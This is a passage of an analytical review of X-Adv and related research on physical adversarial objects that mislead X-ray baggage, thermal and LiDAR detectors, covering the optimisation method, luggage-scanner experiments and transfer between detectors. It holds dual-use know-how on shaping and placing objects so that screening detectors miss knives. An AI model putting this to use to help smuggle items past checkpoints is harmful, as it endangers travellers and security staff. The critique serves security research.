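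The second reason is that covering an item does not fit the definition of an adversarial example, because a dense enough cover removes the evidence a detector needs. If the cover passes 0.1% of the beam, the earlier difference of 0.2 becomes 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level. Neither a screener nor a better detector could find the item in that image. Liu and colleagues therefore require that the adversarial object not overlap the prohibited item.

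Concealment is a matter of degree, since an item under a stack that passes 10% of the beam is partly concealed but still detectable. Banning overlap gives an experiment a clear boundary, but it does not rule out every simpler explanation. Any additional object adds edges to the image, so a fair comparison needs an ordinary object of similar size and material in the same place.

A dense cover is conspicuous to checkpoint staff. *X-Ray Limitations*, a page on the screener training site X-Ray Screener, explains that an opaque area hides objects both in front of and behind it because it affects the whole path of the beam. The page recommends that staff search any bag with such an area by hand, remove the opaque item and scan the bag again.

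Official rules take a similar approach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015, February 2016 version) requires staff to remove any item from cabin baggage if its density impairs the screener's ability to analyse the contents. Staff must also reject or rescreen any bag that remains in doubt. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Transport's *Aviation security equipment exempt from DfT approval* requires X-ray equipment to give a visual indication of materials that the beam cannot penetrate.

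These rules make concealment riskier, because the cover itself is a reason to search the bag. An adversarial object that leaves the rest of the bag readable would not trigger them. The rules also rely on someone noticing the dense area. The same European regulation allows "auto clear software" to analyse an image in place of a screener. The software then has to treat an unreadable area as a reason for an alarm, because a detector trained only to find known items could report nothing for a bag whose contents are hidden.

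## How an attack can work through shape and position

Since print does not show up in an X-ray image and a dense cover counts as concealment, an adversarial object has to affect the detector through its outline, thickness and place in the bag. X-Adv, which Liu and colleagues developed in 2023, searches for a shape and a position that together increase the detector's error. This is difficult because the attacker can change only the object, while the detector receives a scanner's image of it. Hossain and colleagues still cited X-Adv in 2026 as their evidence that physical objects can mislead X-ray detectors.

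Liu and colleagues arrive at shape and position by elimination. They start from Selective Search, an older way of finding objects in photographs, which groups regions by colour, texture, shape and overlap. X-ray imaging removes most of the colour and texture, which leaves shape and overlap. This argument is not very strong, because they assume that current detectors use the same mechanism, whereas Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors they attack, replaced Selective Search with a learned network. But the physics of the scanner leads to the same two properties.

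### A formula in place of the scanner

To improve a shape in small steps, an attacker needs three rates of change: how the thickness of material in the beam changes with the shape, how the displayed colour changes with the thickness, and how the detector's error changes with the colour. Multiplying them gives the effect of the shape on the error. For example, if an extra millimetre of material darkens a spot by 4 levels, and each level raises the error by 0.002, that millimetre raises the error by 0.008. The first rate comes from geometry, and the last comes from a surrogate model whose weights the attacker knows.

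The scanner determines the middle rate, but its processing is confidential and inspectors won't let anyone scan a bag repeatedly. Owning a scanner would not fully solve the problem, because it produces images, not rates of change. The owner would have to alter the object slightly, scan it again and compare the images, once for every adjustable number in the shape. *Transforming a Non-Differentiable Rasterizer into a Differentiable One with Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2024) describes a shortcut for graphics software that uses random changes to estimate the rates. The estimates get noisier with more adjustable numbers, so the search needs more steps.

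Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the scanner with a formula. By the attenuation law, the intensity of the transmitted X-rays falls exponentially with the material's thickness. They assumed that the displayed colour is a linear function of this intensity, so it also follows an exponential curve, with coefficients that depend on the material. They estimated these coefficients from scans of samples of known thickness. A neural network might have captured more detail, but they judged that collecting enough samples to train one would be too costly or even infeasible. The formula is differentiable, which means a computer can calculate exactly how fast its output changes with its input.

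The curve fits the tested samples well. For one material, it explained more than 98% of the variation in two of the three colour components, and the third did not vary. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each curve had three free coefficients to match only eight thicknesses, and the fit was measured on the same samples used to set those coefficients. The test also covered one material at a time, so it does not show how well the model handles overlapping items.

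The model puts the object into a bag by multiplying the object's colours into an existing X-ray image, pixel by pixel. This is better than blending two images at a fixed transparency, which *BGM* (2024) criticises as implausible because transparency in an X-ray image depends on material and thickness. Multiplication would be exact if the pixel values were transmissions, but they are display colours. Suppose an orange area has red, green and blue values of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and a blue object has 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Their product is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which is dark and nearly grey. A real scanner would estimate a new material from the combined readings and might display green. The model is therefore least reliable where different materials overlap, which is common in luggage.

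Medical researchers use more detailed differentiable models of X-ray imaging. *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration* (2025) uses a patient's three-dimensional scan to simulate the images a movable hospital X-ray machine would produce, and adjusts the machine's simulated position to align the scan with a real image. *Geometry Calibration in Tomography with a Differentiable Ray-Based Model* (2026) computes exact rates of change for the geometry of a CT-type scanner. Realism and differentiability can still conflict. According to the 2025 paper, DeepDRR, a more physically accurate simulator, is not differentiable.

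### Keeping the shape makeable

X-Adv represents the object as a mesh, a surface of small triangles joined at their corners. Moving a corner sideways changes the object's outline in the image, and moving it along the beam changes the object's thickness. The three rates of change show which movement of each corner would increase the surrogate's error.

Without further limits, the calculation could easily produce a shape that nobody can make. The detector's error depends only on the image, so neighbouring corners could move in opposite directions and form spikes or surfaces that cut through each other. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues add a smoothness penalty, which grows with the squared difference between the movements of neighbouring corners. If three corners in a row all move 3 units outwards, the penalty is zero. If the middle one moves 3 units inwards instead, its movement differs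 from each neighbour's by 6 units, and the penalty is 36 + 36 = 72. The shape can still change a lot, as long as the change is gradual across the surface.

The smoothness penalty is only a rough proxy for what a manufacturer can produce. For instance, it does not measure whether a wall is thick enough to hold together. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar penalty in attacks on laser sensors and concludes that smoothness and size limits do not adequately capture physical feasibility.

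### Why position needs a search

Liu and colleagues treat position differently because, they write, no gradient is available for it. A gradient is the set of rates of change that a computer uses to decide which way to move. The pixel grid causes the problem. If a pixel counts as covered whenever its centre lies under the object, sliding the object by a hundredth of a pixel usually changes nothing, so the rate of change is zero and gives no direction. Occasionally a pixel switches from uncovered to covered and the error jumps, which doesn't give a useful direction either.

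This obstacle comes from the model, not from X-ray physics. *Differentiable Inverse Graphics for Zero-shot Scene Reconstruction and Robot Grasping* (2026) describes the same difficulty with all-or-nothing pixel masks and credits earlier researchers with soft masks, in which coverage changes gradually. The medical simulators already compute gradients for position. But a gradient is only local. It can show that a small move to the left would help, but not that a spot on the other side of the bag would be much better. A wider search therefore makes sense even when the model supplies gradients.

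X-Adv searches for positions using reinforcement learning, or learning from trial and reward. It divides the permitted area into a finite set of positions. A small network selects one, the surrogate processes the simulated image, and the surrogate's error serves as the reward. The network then becomes more likely to select positions that earned a high reward. This process does not require calculating the rate at which error changes with position. Checking every possibility would be impractical with more than one object, since three objects and 100 candidate positions already allow a million combinations.

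MohajerAnsari and colleagues divide the task similarly in their attack on camera-based detectors. They place the patch with a trial-and-reward method and adjust its pattern with gradient-style updates. They have to estimate those updates from the detector's scores because they assume no access to its weights.

### The objective and a shortcut in solving it

In general form, X-Adv looks for the shape s and position c that maximise

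E(f(R(B, s, c)), y) − β · D(s).

- B is the bag with its contents, and R is the formula that stands in for the scanner.
- f is the surrogate model, y is the correct label, and E measures how wrong the surrogate's labels are.
- D is the smoothness penalty, and β sets its weight.

The first term rewards an object that misleads the surrogate, and the second penalizes shapes that are hard to make. E covers the labels but not the location of the boxes.

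Shape and position interact because a detector responds to an object together with its surroundings. An outline that confuses the detector beside a handle may do nothing beside a blade. Liu and colleagues describe their method as a joint optimisation, but it runs in sequence. It first searches for a position using the plain starting shape, then fixes the position and adjusts the shape. These invented error values show what that can miss:

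| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain starting shape | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Best shape for that position | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The sequential method chooses position 1 and ends at 0.60, although 0.80 was possible. A poor attack result from X-Adv therefore does not prove that a detector is safe, because the method is not guaranteed to find the worst case.

### Assumptions that a real bag can break

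The calculation starts with an X-ray image of the packed bag, in which the prohibited item's label and bounding box are known. Travellers do not normally have such an image, and the bag's contents may shift on the way to the scanner. In the physical tests, small shifts and rotations of the adversarial objects weakened the attack considerably, and random placement weakened it further.

The box also defines where the object may go. Liu and colleagues say the object must not cover the prohibited item, but their implementation excludes only the central part of the box. The outer part may contain empty space or one end of a knife, so partial covering may have contributed to the measured effect.

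Of X-Adv's assumptions, a fixed top-down view is the least likely to hold in a real bag. Tilting a thin, flat object by an angle θ shrinks its outline in one direction to cos θ of its original size and lengthens the beam's path through it by a factor of 1/cos θ. At 30 degrees the outline is 87% as wide and the path 15% longer, and at 60 degrees the outline is half as wide and the path twice as long. Tilting therefore changes both properties that X-Adv adjusted. A scanner with a second view at right angles also records a different outline, which X-Adv does not account for.

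The scanner formula holds up somewhat better. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one scanner model and ran their physical tests on another, and the objects still had a strong effect. The attack can evidently tolerate some mismatch between scanners, but two machines are too few to establish how much. The researchers had no access to the commercial scanner's detection software, so they tested detectors they had trained themselves.

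The last assumption is that the surrogate detector resembles the target. Liu and colleagues assume that both perform the same task, and their objects do transfer between research detectors, with some loss of effectiveness. The assumption might fail at a checkpoint, where the detector may have been trained on different images and use a different set of labels.

### Thermal cameras and LiDAR

Liu and colleagues suggest that X-Adv could serve as a general framework for sensors that limit what an attacker can show them. If they are right that a sensor's physics determines which properties an attack can use, attacks on other sensors that ignore surface colour, such as thermal cameras and LiDAR, should also rely on something other than printed patterns.

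| Sensor | What it measures | What an attacker might change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Visible light from the nearest surface | Colour and printed pattern |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation from surfaces | Temperature, ability to radiate heat, layout of warm and cool areas |
| LiDAR | Travel time and strength of returning laser pulses | Shape, reflectivity, nearby objects |
| X-ray scanner | Attenuation along the whole beam path | Outline, thickness, material, position |

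Results from thermal imaging fit the claim that an attack can work through shape. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks on thermal cameras should not imitate the fine textures used against ordinary cameras, because heat spreads, the sensors have low resolution and the image has only one channel. They use smooth shapes instead and report a success rate of 92.59% in physical tests. *AdvDyn* (2026) also mentions the blurring of sharp boundaries. It proposes a patch that electrically changes how strongly a surface radiates heat without changing its temperature.

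In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attached insulating patches, which look dark to a thermal camera, to the inside of a coat. Indoors, the detector missed 80.11% of people when the patches were in a computed arrangement, 26.53% when the same number were arranged randomly as a control, and 7.12% when people wore ordinary clothing. The arrangement therefore mattered much more than the presence of the material. In simulation, adding patches beyond a certain number made the attack slightly weaker, so the effect did not come just from covering more of the body.

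Zhu and colleagues report that in hot weather the patches approach body temperature and the pattern fades from the image. Weather doesn't affect an X-ray attack in this way, because attenuation hardly changes with temperature.

Like Liu and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues modelled the sensor using real measurements. They wrapped thermal photographs around a three-dimensional model of a person. Their simulation is differentiable with respect to the patches' positions and orientations, so they optimised both with gradients. Hu and colleagues used a gradient-free search for the same type of sensor. The sensor's physics restricts what an attacker can vary, but whether the attacker can search with gradients depends on how the sensor is modelled.

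Zhu and colleagues also optimised for views from all around the person, with random variations in position and brightness. At a fixed distance, the attack succeeded more than 77% of the time at every angle they tested, so a physical attack need not depend on one view. The result does not carry over directly to X-rays, because a coat can show different patches on each side, whereas an X-ray image combines the near and far sides of an object.

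An attack on LiDAR, which produces a cloud of points in space, can have nearly the same objective as X-Adv. Cheng and colleagues combine detector error with a smoothness penalty to shape an object on the roof of a car. They fix the object's position in advance and set the strength of all returning pulses to zero to study geometry alone. On one detector, a plain sphere reduced average precision by 26% and the optimised shape reduced it by 44%. When they moved the objects to a simulated dataset, however, the sphere was slightly more effective on two of the five detectors. Without the sphere as a control, they might have credited the optimised shape with an effect that any object of that size would have had.

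Reflectivity matters too, which supports the claim that an attack can use whatever the sensor records. *OBJVanish* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered simulated pedestrians one property at a time. In one scene, changing the strength of the returning pulses reduced detection rates by 7 to 16 percentage points across six detectors. Changing the body's structure had a more uneven effect. One detector's rate fell from 83.6% to 23.4%, while another's barely changed, from 83.1% to 82.9%. The physics was the same for both, so whether changing a recorded property affects detection also depends on the detector.

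Combining the pedestrian with other objects had the largest effect in that scene, lowering detection rates to between 21% and 38%, from between 81% and 91% for the unaltered figure. Some of this drop could be ordinary concealment, because a box or an umbrella can block the laser's view of the person, so the result is not clear support for attacks through nearby objects. The same difficulty arises when an object partly covers a knife.

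*MirrorDrift* (2026) cites earlier work in which reflective surfaces added false points to a LiDAR scan or suppressed returns from real objects. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) explain in *MirrorGuard* that such false points are hard to recognise because the sensor receives its own pulses and times them correctly, but calculates positions as if the pulses had travelled in a straight line. A copy of a real object then appears where there is no object.

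Defenders can also use physics to detect false points created by a mirror. These points must appear behind the mirror, where the sensor has no direct view. The pulse also reflects off the mirror twice, so a mirror that returns 90% of the light each time leaves 81% of the expected signal. Using these checks, Bouferroum and colleagues removed 96.31% of a false vehicle's points in real recordings, and 98.30% of the points they removed were false. Their work covers only a stationary, flat mirror that adds an object, not attacks that hide one. The checks have no direct counterpart for X-Adv, because an adversarial object in a bag really is where the scanner shows it, and its attenuation is genuine.

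## What the luggage experiments found

X-Adv relies on a simplified model of the scanner and on a surrogate detector, so only experiments can show whether its objects work. Liu and colleagues added simulated objects to existing X-ray images, put printed objects into real bags, and then scanned a larger set of bags several times with more objects each time. The detectors lost accuracy in every experiment, but how much they lost depended heavily on where the objects lay. None of the experiments tested detection software that checkpoints use.

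### Simulated objects in existing images

For the digital tests, Liu and colleagues trained SSD, Faster R-CNN, DOAM and LIM on both OPIXray and HiXray. They attacked each detector in the white-box setting by adding four small simulated objects to each image. As a control, they repeated the test with plain objects whose shape and position X-Adv had not optimised. They measured detection performance as mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

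| Dataset | Detector | No objects | Plain objects | X-Adv objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | SSD | 72.23 | 61.46 | 19.20 |
| OPIXray | Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 53.05 | 23.33 |
| OPIXray | DOAM | 74.02 | 67.79 | 23.05 |
| OPIXray | LIM | 73.07 | 66.44 | 22.46 |
| HiXray | SSD | 63.06 | 56.94 | 33.41 |
| HiXray | Faster R-CNN | 66.91 | 58.60 | 39.39 |
| HiXray | DOAM | 63.43 | 54.23 | 38.96 |
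| HiXray | LIM | 64.84 | 55.34 | 32.53 |

The detectors' mAP fell by an average of about 49 points on OPIXray and 28 on HiXray, or about 69% and 44% of their original scores. Liu and colleagues give these falls as roughly 50% and 30%, but those figures are points on the mAP scale.

The four detectors have much in common. According to their conference slides, Liu and colleagues used versions of DOAM and LIM that are both built on SSD, and all four detectors extract image features with the same type of network, VGG-16. The averages therefore cover three SSD-based detectors and one with a different design, Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN lost the least on OPIXray, at 42 points, but was close to the average on HiXray.

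The HiXray average slightly understates the attack's effect. Even without an attack, all four detectors had an AP below 0.1 for one of the eight classes, non-metallic lighters, so the AP for that class could hardly drop. The average drop over the other seven classes is about 33 points. However, Liu and colleagues attacked only the HiXray images that show a single prohibited item, about 3,227 images or roughly a third of the test set. Cani and colleagues count about 2.3 prohibited items per image in the dataset, so the test left out many of its more typical bags.

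X-Adv designed each set of shapes for ten images, which suggests that a shape does not have to suit one particular bag. But Liu and colleagues measured the attack on the same ten images, so this test does not show how well the shapes would work in other images.

### Clutter, shape and position

Adding any four objects clutters a bag, so the control used plain ones to measure the effect of clutter alone. They lowered mAP by an average of 9 points on OPIXray and 8 on HiXray, which is 18% and 29% of the full effect. Liu and colleagues take this modest loss as evidence that the detectors were not simply badly trained. That is reasonable overall, but clutter caused most of the loss in some classes. DOAM's AP for cosmetics on HiXray fell from 41.70 to 14.32 with plain objects, and X-Adv lowered it only a further 10 points.

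Another experiment helps to separate shape from position. Liu and colleagues attacked DOAM with optimised shapes each time, but changed how they chose the positions. Fixed positions gave an mAP of 51.64 on OPIXray and random positions near the prohibited item gave 38.11. A greedy search, which tries a plain object at each candidate position and keeps the best, gave 29.38. X-Adv's learned search gave 23.05. Together with the control, these figures allow a rough breakdown of DOAM's loss:

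| Step | Points lost on OPIXray | Points lost on HiXray |
|---|---|---|
| Adding plain objects | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| Optimising their shape at fixed positions | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| Searching for positions as well | 28.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 51.0 | 24.5 |

Position seems to matter much more for the knives and scissors in OPIXray than for the everyday items in HiXray. The breakdown is only approximate, because Liu and colleagues do not say whether the plain objects occupied the same fixed positions. They also report no test of plain objects in the positions the search selected. If plain objects there had lowered mAP nearly as much as the optimised ones, shape would matter less than the table implies.

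A comparison with an adapted version of Brown and colleagues' patch also suggests that position matters. Liu and colleagues kept a flat patch at fixed positions and optimised its thickness point by point, which allows more detail than a smooth mesh but produces an object that nobody could make. On OPIXray, the patch lowered DOAM's mAP only to 42.04, which is 19 points higher than X-Adv's result. On HiXray, where position mattered less, it lowered mAP to 42.20 and the gap was only 3 points.

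It is less clear how much of the position effect comes from partly covering the prohibited item, which X-Adv's implementation permits at the edges of the bounding box. When Liu and colleagues deliberately laid a plain rectangle over the item, DOAM's mAP on OPIXray fell by about 25 points to 49.48, four times the drop caused by plain objects that did not have to cover anything. Some of X-Adv's advantage could therefore be ordinary concealment. An optimised object on top of the item lowered mAP to 25.28. Liu and colleagues conclude that avoiding overlap makes the attack stronger, since X-Adv lowered mAP to 23.05, but a difference of 2 points is weak support for that. Repeating the search without allowing objects anywhere in the bounding box would show how much of the advantage comes from concealment.

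The results also depend on the material. All the X-Adv scores above are for one simulated material. With two others, DOAM's mAP on OPIXray fell only to about 55, though both still lowered it more than the plain objects did.

### Which items remained detectable

The four detectors lost only 0.7 to 4.1 AP points on laptops, and all still scored above 94. Liu and colleagues suggest that a laptop fills so much of the image that a small object nearby leaves plenty of evidence for the detectors to use.

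Size can't be the whole explanation, because items of broadly similar size had very different results. DOAM's AP for mobile phones fell from 94.68 to 77.38, while its AP for one type of power bank fell from 64.71 to 5.21. Phones were much easier to detect before the attack, which may have given them more margin. But multi-tool knives, which were DOAM's second-easiest class on OPIXray, had the largest drop in AP, from 80.55 to 9.45. Scissors remained the most detectable class, at 64.80, perhaps again because of their distinctive shape.

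The smaller average fall on HiXray is therefore not very reassuring. Laptops, phones and tablets reduce the average fall. OPIXray is the more relevant dataset for weapons.

### Misses and false boxes

Most of these results come from untargeted attacks, and mAP does not separate misses from false boxes. Liu and colleagues counted misses directly for one detector, DOAM on OPIXray, at a confidence threshold of 0.8, and compared the untargeted attack with the targeted one.

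| Attack | mAP | Missed items |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted (any wrong label) | 23.05 | 1,274 |
| Targeted | 38.82 | 1,632 |

The targeted attack caused 358 more misses than the untargeted attack, even though it lowered mAP less. Liu and colleagues explain that the untargeted attack produces more false boxes with high confidence, which lower the precision. The targeted attack leaves fewer boxes of any kind. That is more useful to someone trying to get a knife through a checkpoint, so the attack with the lowest mAP in the study is not the most dangerous one.

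The test set has 1,776 images, and if each contains about one prohibited item, the detector missed roughly 72% of them under the untargeted attack and 92% under the targeted one. Liu and colleagues do not report how many items DOAM misses at the same threshold without an attack, so it is unclear how many of these misses the attacks caused. The threshold of 0.8 is fairly strict, and the detector could miss many knives even without an attack.

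### Printed objects in real bags

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues used X-Adv to design 16 objects against DOAM and then printed them. They packed the objects into fabric and plastic containers with laptops, headphones and other belongings borrowed from staff and students. Workers passed the containers through a commercial scanner of a type common at railway stations and airports, producing 80 scans that contained adversarial objects. The researchers then ran the detectors on these images.

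The test compared three ways of placing the objects. In the first, each object lay at the position X-Adv had selected. The second added small random shifts and rotations of up to 30 degrees, to imitate contents moving in transit. In the third, the objects lay at random positions in the bag. Liu and colleagues also simulated the attack on the same 80 images.

| Condition | DOAM | LIM | Faster R-CNN |
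|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial objects | 91.35 | 96.20 | 95.35 |
| Simulated attack | 30.28 | 29.56 | 27.18 |
| Printed objects, chosen positions | 33.16 | 29.46 | 24.67 |
| Printed objects, small shifts and rotations | 50.97 | 51.38 | 57.38 |
| Printed objects, random placement | 76.17 | 77.26 | 75.57 |

The printed objects lowered mAP by 58 to 71 points at the chosen positions. This is the study's most important result because it shows the effect also occurs on a real scanner whose processing the researchers did not know.

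Liu and colleagues write that the physical attack was weaker than the digital one, and attribute this to the gap between simulation and reality. In their results, the physical attack was clearly weaker only against DOAM, where mAP was about 3 points higher with the printed objects than with the simulated ones. For LIM the two results were practically equal, and for Faster R-CNN the printed objects lowered mAP by 2.5 points more than the simulated ones.

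With a sample of 80 scans, differences this small are probably due to chance. If the scans are evenly divided among the four classes, each class has about 20 items, and a single item changes its recall by 5 points. For a detector that finds half of 20 items, the standard error of the recall is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 points. Averaging four such classes halves this to just under 6. AP is not a simple proportion, so the calculation is only a guide, but it suggests that chance could easily produce a gap of 3 points and is very unlikely to produce a fall of 58. The scans are also not fully independent, since the same 16 objects appear in them repeatedly. Liu and colleagues do not make clear whether they used 80 scans for each kind of placement or 80 across all three.

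Movement greatly weakened the attack. Averaged over the three detectors, mAP fell by 65 points with chosen positions, 41 after small shifts and rotations, and 18 with random placement. The chosen positions also depend on an X-ray image of the packed bag, so the 65-point drop is close to a worst case, and a real attempt would probably be less effective.

When the adversarial objects were placed at random, the detectors lost 15 to 20 points, similar to what Cani and colleagues' detectors lost on PIDray's deliberately hidden items. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different detectors and images, but it suggests that badly placed adversarial objects offer little advantage over hiding an item in the usual way.

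Even this smaller loss may not be due to the objects' shape. Liu and colleagues don't report a physical test with plain printed objects, although plain objects lowered the detectors' scores by 6 to 12 points in the digital tests. Clutter alone can't explain the difference of 43 to 51 points between chosen and random positions, because the objects were the same in both, but partial covering could have contributed to it, as in the digital tests.

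The differences between classes were much the same as in simulation. With printed objects at the chosen positions, the three detectors still had an AP of 63 to 74 for scissors, but none reached 45 for any kind of knife. DOAM's AP for utility knives fell from 83.18 to 3.46.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether objects that X-Adv had generated for one set of prohibited items would work on another. In simulation, shapes made for HiXray's everyday items lowered the mAP for OPIXray's cutting tools to 29.40, compared with 23.05 for shapes made for the cutting tools themselves. In a physical version of the test, the mAP was 45.52 instead of 33.16. Liu and colleagues call both losses slight, though in the physical test the attack lost about a fifth of its effect. The shapes are therefore only partly specific to the item, which makes it less likely that the attack works only for a few pairings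 of shape and item.

### One to four objects in the same bag

The largest physical test uses a dataset that Liu and colleagues call XAD. Its training part has 4,537 scans without adversarial objects. For the test part, they packed 210 different layouts and scanned each one five times, first as it was and then with one, two, three and four adversarial objects. This gave 1,050 scans, 840 of them with adversarial objects. DOAM, trained on the first part, produced these scores:

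| Objects added | mAP | Scissors | Folding knife | Straight knife | Utility knife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.74 | 96.29 | 86.98 | 84.86 | 98.84 |
| 1 | 72.98 | 79.25 | 61.32 | 69.30 | 82.04 |
| 2 | 50.10 | 66.47 | 33.79 | 60.84 | 39.29 |
| 3 | 30.83 | 55.76 | 18.59 | 41.15 | 7.82 |
| 4 | 27.50 | 53.63 | 15.19 | 35.17 | 6.00 |

XAD is stronger evidence than the 80 scans because each class has at least 50 test items, so one unusual bag matters less. The same layout was also scanned five times, so differences between bags can't explain the trend, as they could in Wei and colleagues' occlusion test.

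Each of the first three objects lowered the detector's score by about 19 to 23 points, but the fourth lowered it by only 3. Utility knives went from the easiest class to detect to the hardest, and by the fourth object their AP could hardly fall any further. But scissors still had an AP above 55 after the third object, and the fourth lowered it by only about 2 more points. Low remaining AP therefore does not fully explain why the curve flattens.

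The series does not isolate the effect of the adversarial shapes. Each additional object also adds clutter and takes up more of the image, and the dataset has no matching scans with plain objects. In a digital experiment that kept the total area constant, using more objects still usually lowered mAP, so area is probably not the only factor.

Liu and colleagues don't say exactly how they chose the positions for XAD. They probably used selected positions, because DOAM's score with four objects, 27.50, is much closer to its earlier result with chosen positions (33.16) than with random placement (76.17). If so, the dataset represents a well-informed attacker, and its scores understate how well detectors would do against someone who packs without an X-ray image of the bag.

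The published counts for XAD are slightly inconsistent. For instance, the breakdown of training images by the number of items they contain adds up to 4,327, not 4,537. This doesn't affect the test scores. More importantly, every bag in XAD contains a prohibited item, as in OPIXray and HiXray, so tests on XAD can't show whether an adversarial object in a harmless bag would raise a false alarm.

### A commercial scanner with research detectors

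Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that they successfully attacked a commercial X-ray security inspection system, and in their ethics statement that even commercial systems are easy to deceive. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because only the scanner was commercial. Its detection software is a trade secret, so they used their own detectors, including a Faster R-CNN that they describe as similar to the commercial software. They offer no evidence for this similarity and could hardly have obtained any.

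The three detectors in the physical test were trained on XAD's training images, which came from the same scanner and research group as the test images. This probably helps explain why they scored 91 to 96 on bags without adversarial objects, while the same designs scored 65 to 74 on OPIXray. It may also have made them easier to mislead, because none of their training images contained an adversarial object, and a detector trained on a limited range of bags may perform badly on unfamiliar shapes. A manufacturer with far more varied training data might have a more resistant detector, or a less resistant one, and only a test of the commercial software could show which.

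The slides call the physical tests black-box, which is accurate for the scanner but overstated for some of the detectors. X-Adv designed the objects against DOAM, which was also one of the targets. LIM shares DOAM's SSD base, so these two tests are closer to NIST's gray-box setting. Faster R-CNN comes closest to an unknown target, and it had the largest fall with chosen positions, so the attack does not seem to depend on a close match between the surrogate and the target.

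All four detector designs date from 2021 or earlier. Newer detectors score better on ordinary scans, but that does not show they would resist an object designed to mislead them.

### No published replication

Liu and colleagues presented X-Adv at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2023. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the physical test, and no later study appears to have put newly designed adversarial objects through a luggage scanner.

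Research on physical attacks has continued outside X-ray screening. *Review of physical adversarial attacks against visual deep learning models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 114 papers published since 2016 and groups their applications into natural images, faces, autonomous driving, pedestrians and remote sensing, with no category for X-ray screening. Newer X-ray datasets have concentrated on ordinary concealment. For example, the real scans that Velayudhan and colleagues collected for STCray include deliberately hidden threats.

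The physical evidence therefore comes from one research group and one model of scanner. Other researchers could run newer detectors on the XAD scans to see whether those particular objects still work. They would need new designs or new scans to learn whether X-Adv could produce new objects that work against the newer detectors, or whether the printed ones would have the same effect in another manufacturer's machine. Those tests would preferably include plain objects of the same size and material as a control.

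## Transfer between detectors and scanners, and false alarms from look-alikes

A black-box attack on baggage screening depends on transfer, because querying the target and learning from its outputs takes far too many attempts. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that query-based attacks need 1,000 to 100,000 queries per adversarial example, and in baggage screening each query would mean sending a bag through the scanner again. An object designed on a surrogate detector has to work on a detector with a different design, different training images and often a different scanner.

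### Designing on one detector, attacking another

A simplified calculation shows why an attack usually loses strength when it transfers. Let g be the gradient of the target's error with respect to the object's shape. Of all small changes of length ε, the one along g raises the error most, by ε‖g‖. The attacker can compute only the surrogate's gradient, h. A change of the same length along h raises the target's error by

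ε‖g‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g and h. If the two detectors respond to the same features, θ is small and the attack keeps most of its strength. At 50 degrees it keeps 64%, and at 90 degrees it has no effect. The changes that X-Adv makes to a shape are not small, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Liu and colleagues measured transfer in simulation. They designed objects on each of their four detectors and used them against the other three. The table shows how many mAP points each target lost on OPIXray, rounded to whole points:

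| Surrogate | Loss for SSD | Loss for Faster R-CNN | Loss for DOAM | Loss for LIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 53 | 35 | 30 | 34 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27 | 42 | 19 | 19 |
| DOAM | 36 | 36 | 51 | 33 |
| LIM | 45 | 37 | 35 | 51 |

DOAM's score fell from 74.02 to 23.05 when DOAM was its own surrogate, but only to between 38.59 and 55.12 when the other three detectors were surrogates. Averaged over all targets, transferred attacks lowered scores by 32 points and white-box attacks by 49. On HiXray, the average drops were 19 and 28 points. Transferred attacks therefore kept about two thirds of the white-box effect on both datasets. However, plain objects alone lowered scores by 8 or 9 points, and after subtracting that from both drops, transferred attacks kept a little over half of the effect.

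Transfer depended more on which detector was the surrogate than on how similar it was to the target. On OPIXray, objects designed on the three SSD-based detectors lowered Faster R-CNN's score by about 36 points, the same drop they caused when transferred among the SSD-based detectors. Objects designed on Faster R-CNN lowered the SSD-based detectors' scores by only 22 points. Liu and colleagues used a weaker smoothness penalty with Faster R-CNN, which may have made its objects more specific to that detector, but they did not test this.

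These results may overstate how well the attack transfers, because the four detectors have more in common than an attacker could count on. They all use VGG-16 as their backbone (the part that extracts image features) and started from weights trained on the same collection of everyday photographs. The surrogate and target were also trained on the same X-ray dataset.

Arakelyan and colleagues' results suggest that a shared backbone can greatly help attacks transfer. They trained 352 image classifiers on 21 families of public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between models with the same backbone. An attack that used only the backbone, with no knowledge of how the target's developers had adapted it, outperformed strong query-based attacks and came close to white-box ones. This is indirect evidence for X-ray screening because the attacks altered the pixels of ordinary pictures. *STROKE*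 (2026), also a study of altered images, found moderate transfer between related convolutional networks, the type that includes VGG-16. Transfer was lower between these and transformers, a newer type that relates distant parts of an image directly. Several of the detectors that Cani and colleagues tested use transformers, and Liu and colleagues have no results for any of those detectors.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, distinguishes transfer between architectures from transfer between models with different training data. The table above covers the first kind. Liu and colleagues tested the second when they tried HiXray shapes on OPIXray, but both detectors were DOAM. An attacker at a checkpoint would probably face both changes at once, and the losses in attack success could add up.

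Average results over many images also don't reliably predict what will happen with a single bag. Arakelyan and colleagues cite earlier work that found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial example would transfer to an unseen model. That uncertainty matters to an attacker who gets one attempt and risks arrest if it fails.

### Moving a detector to another scanner

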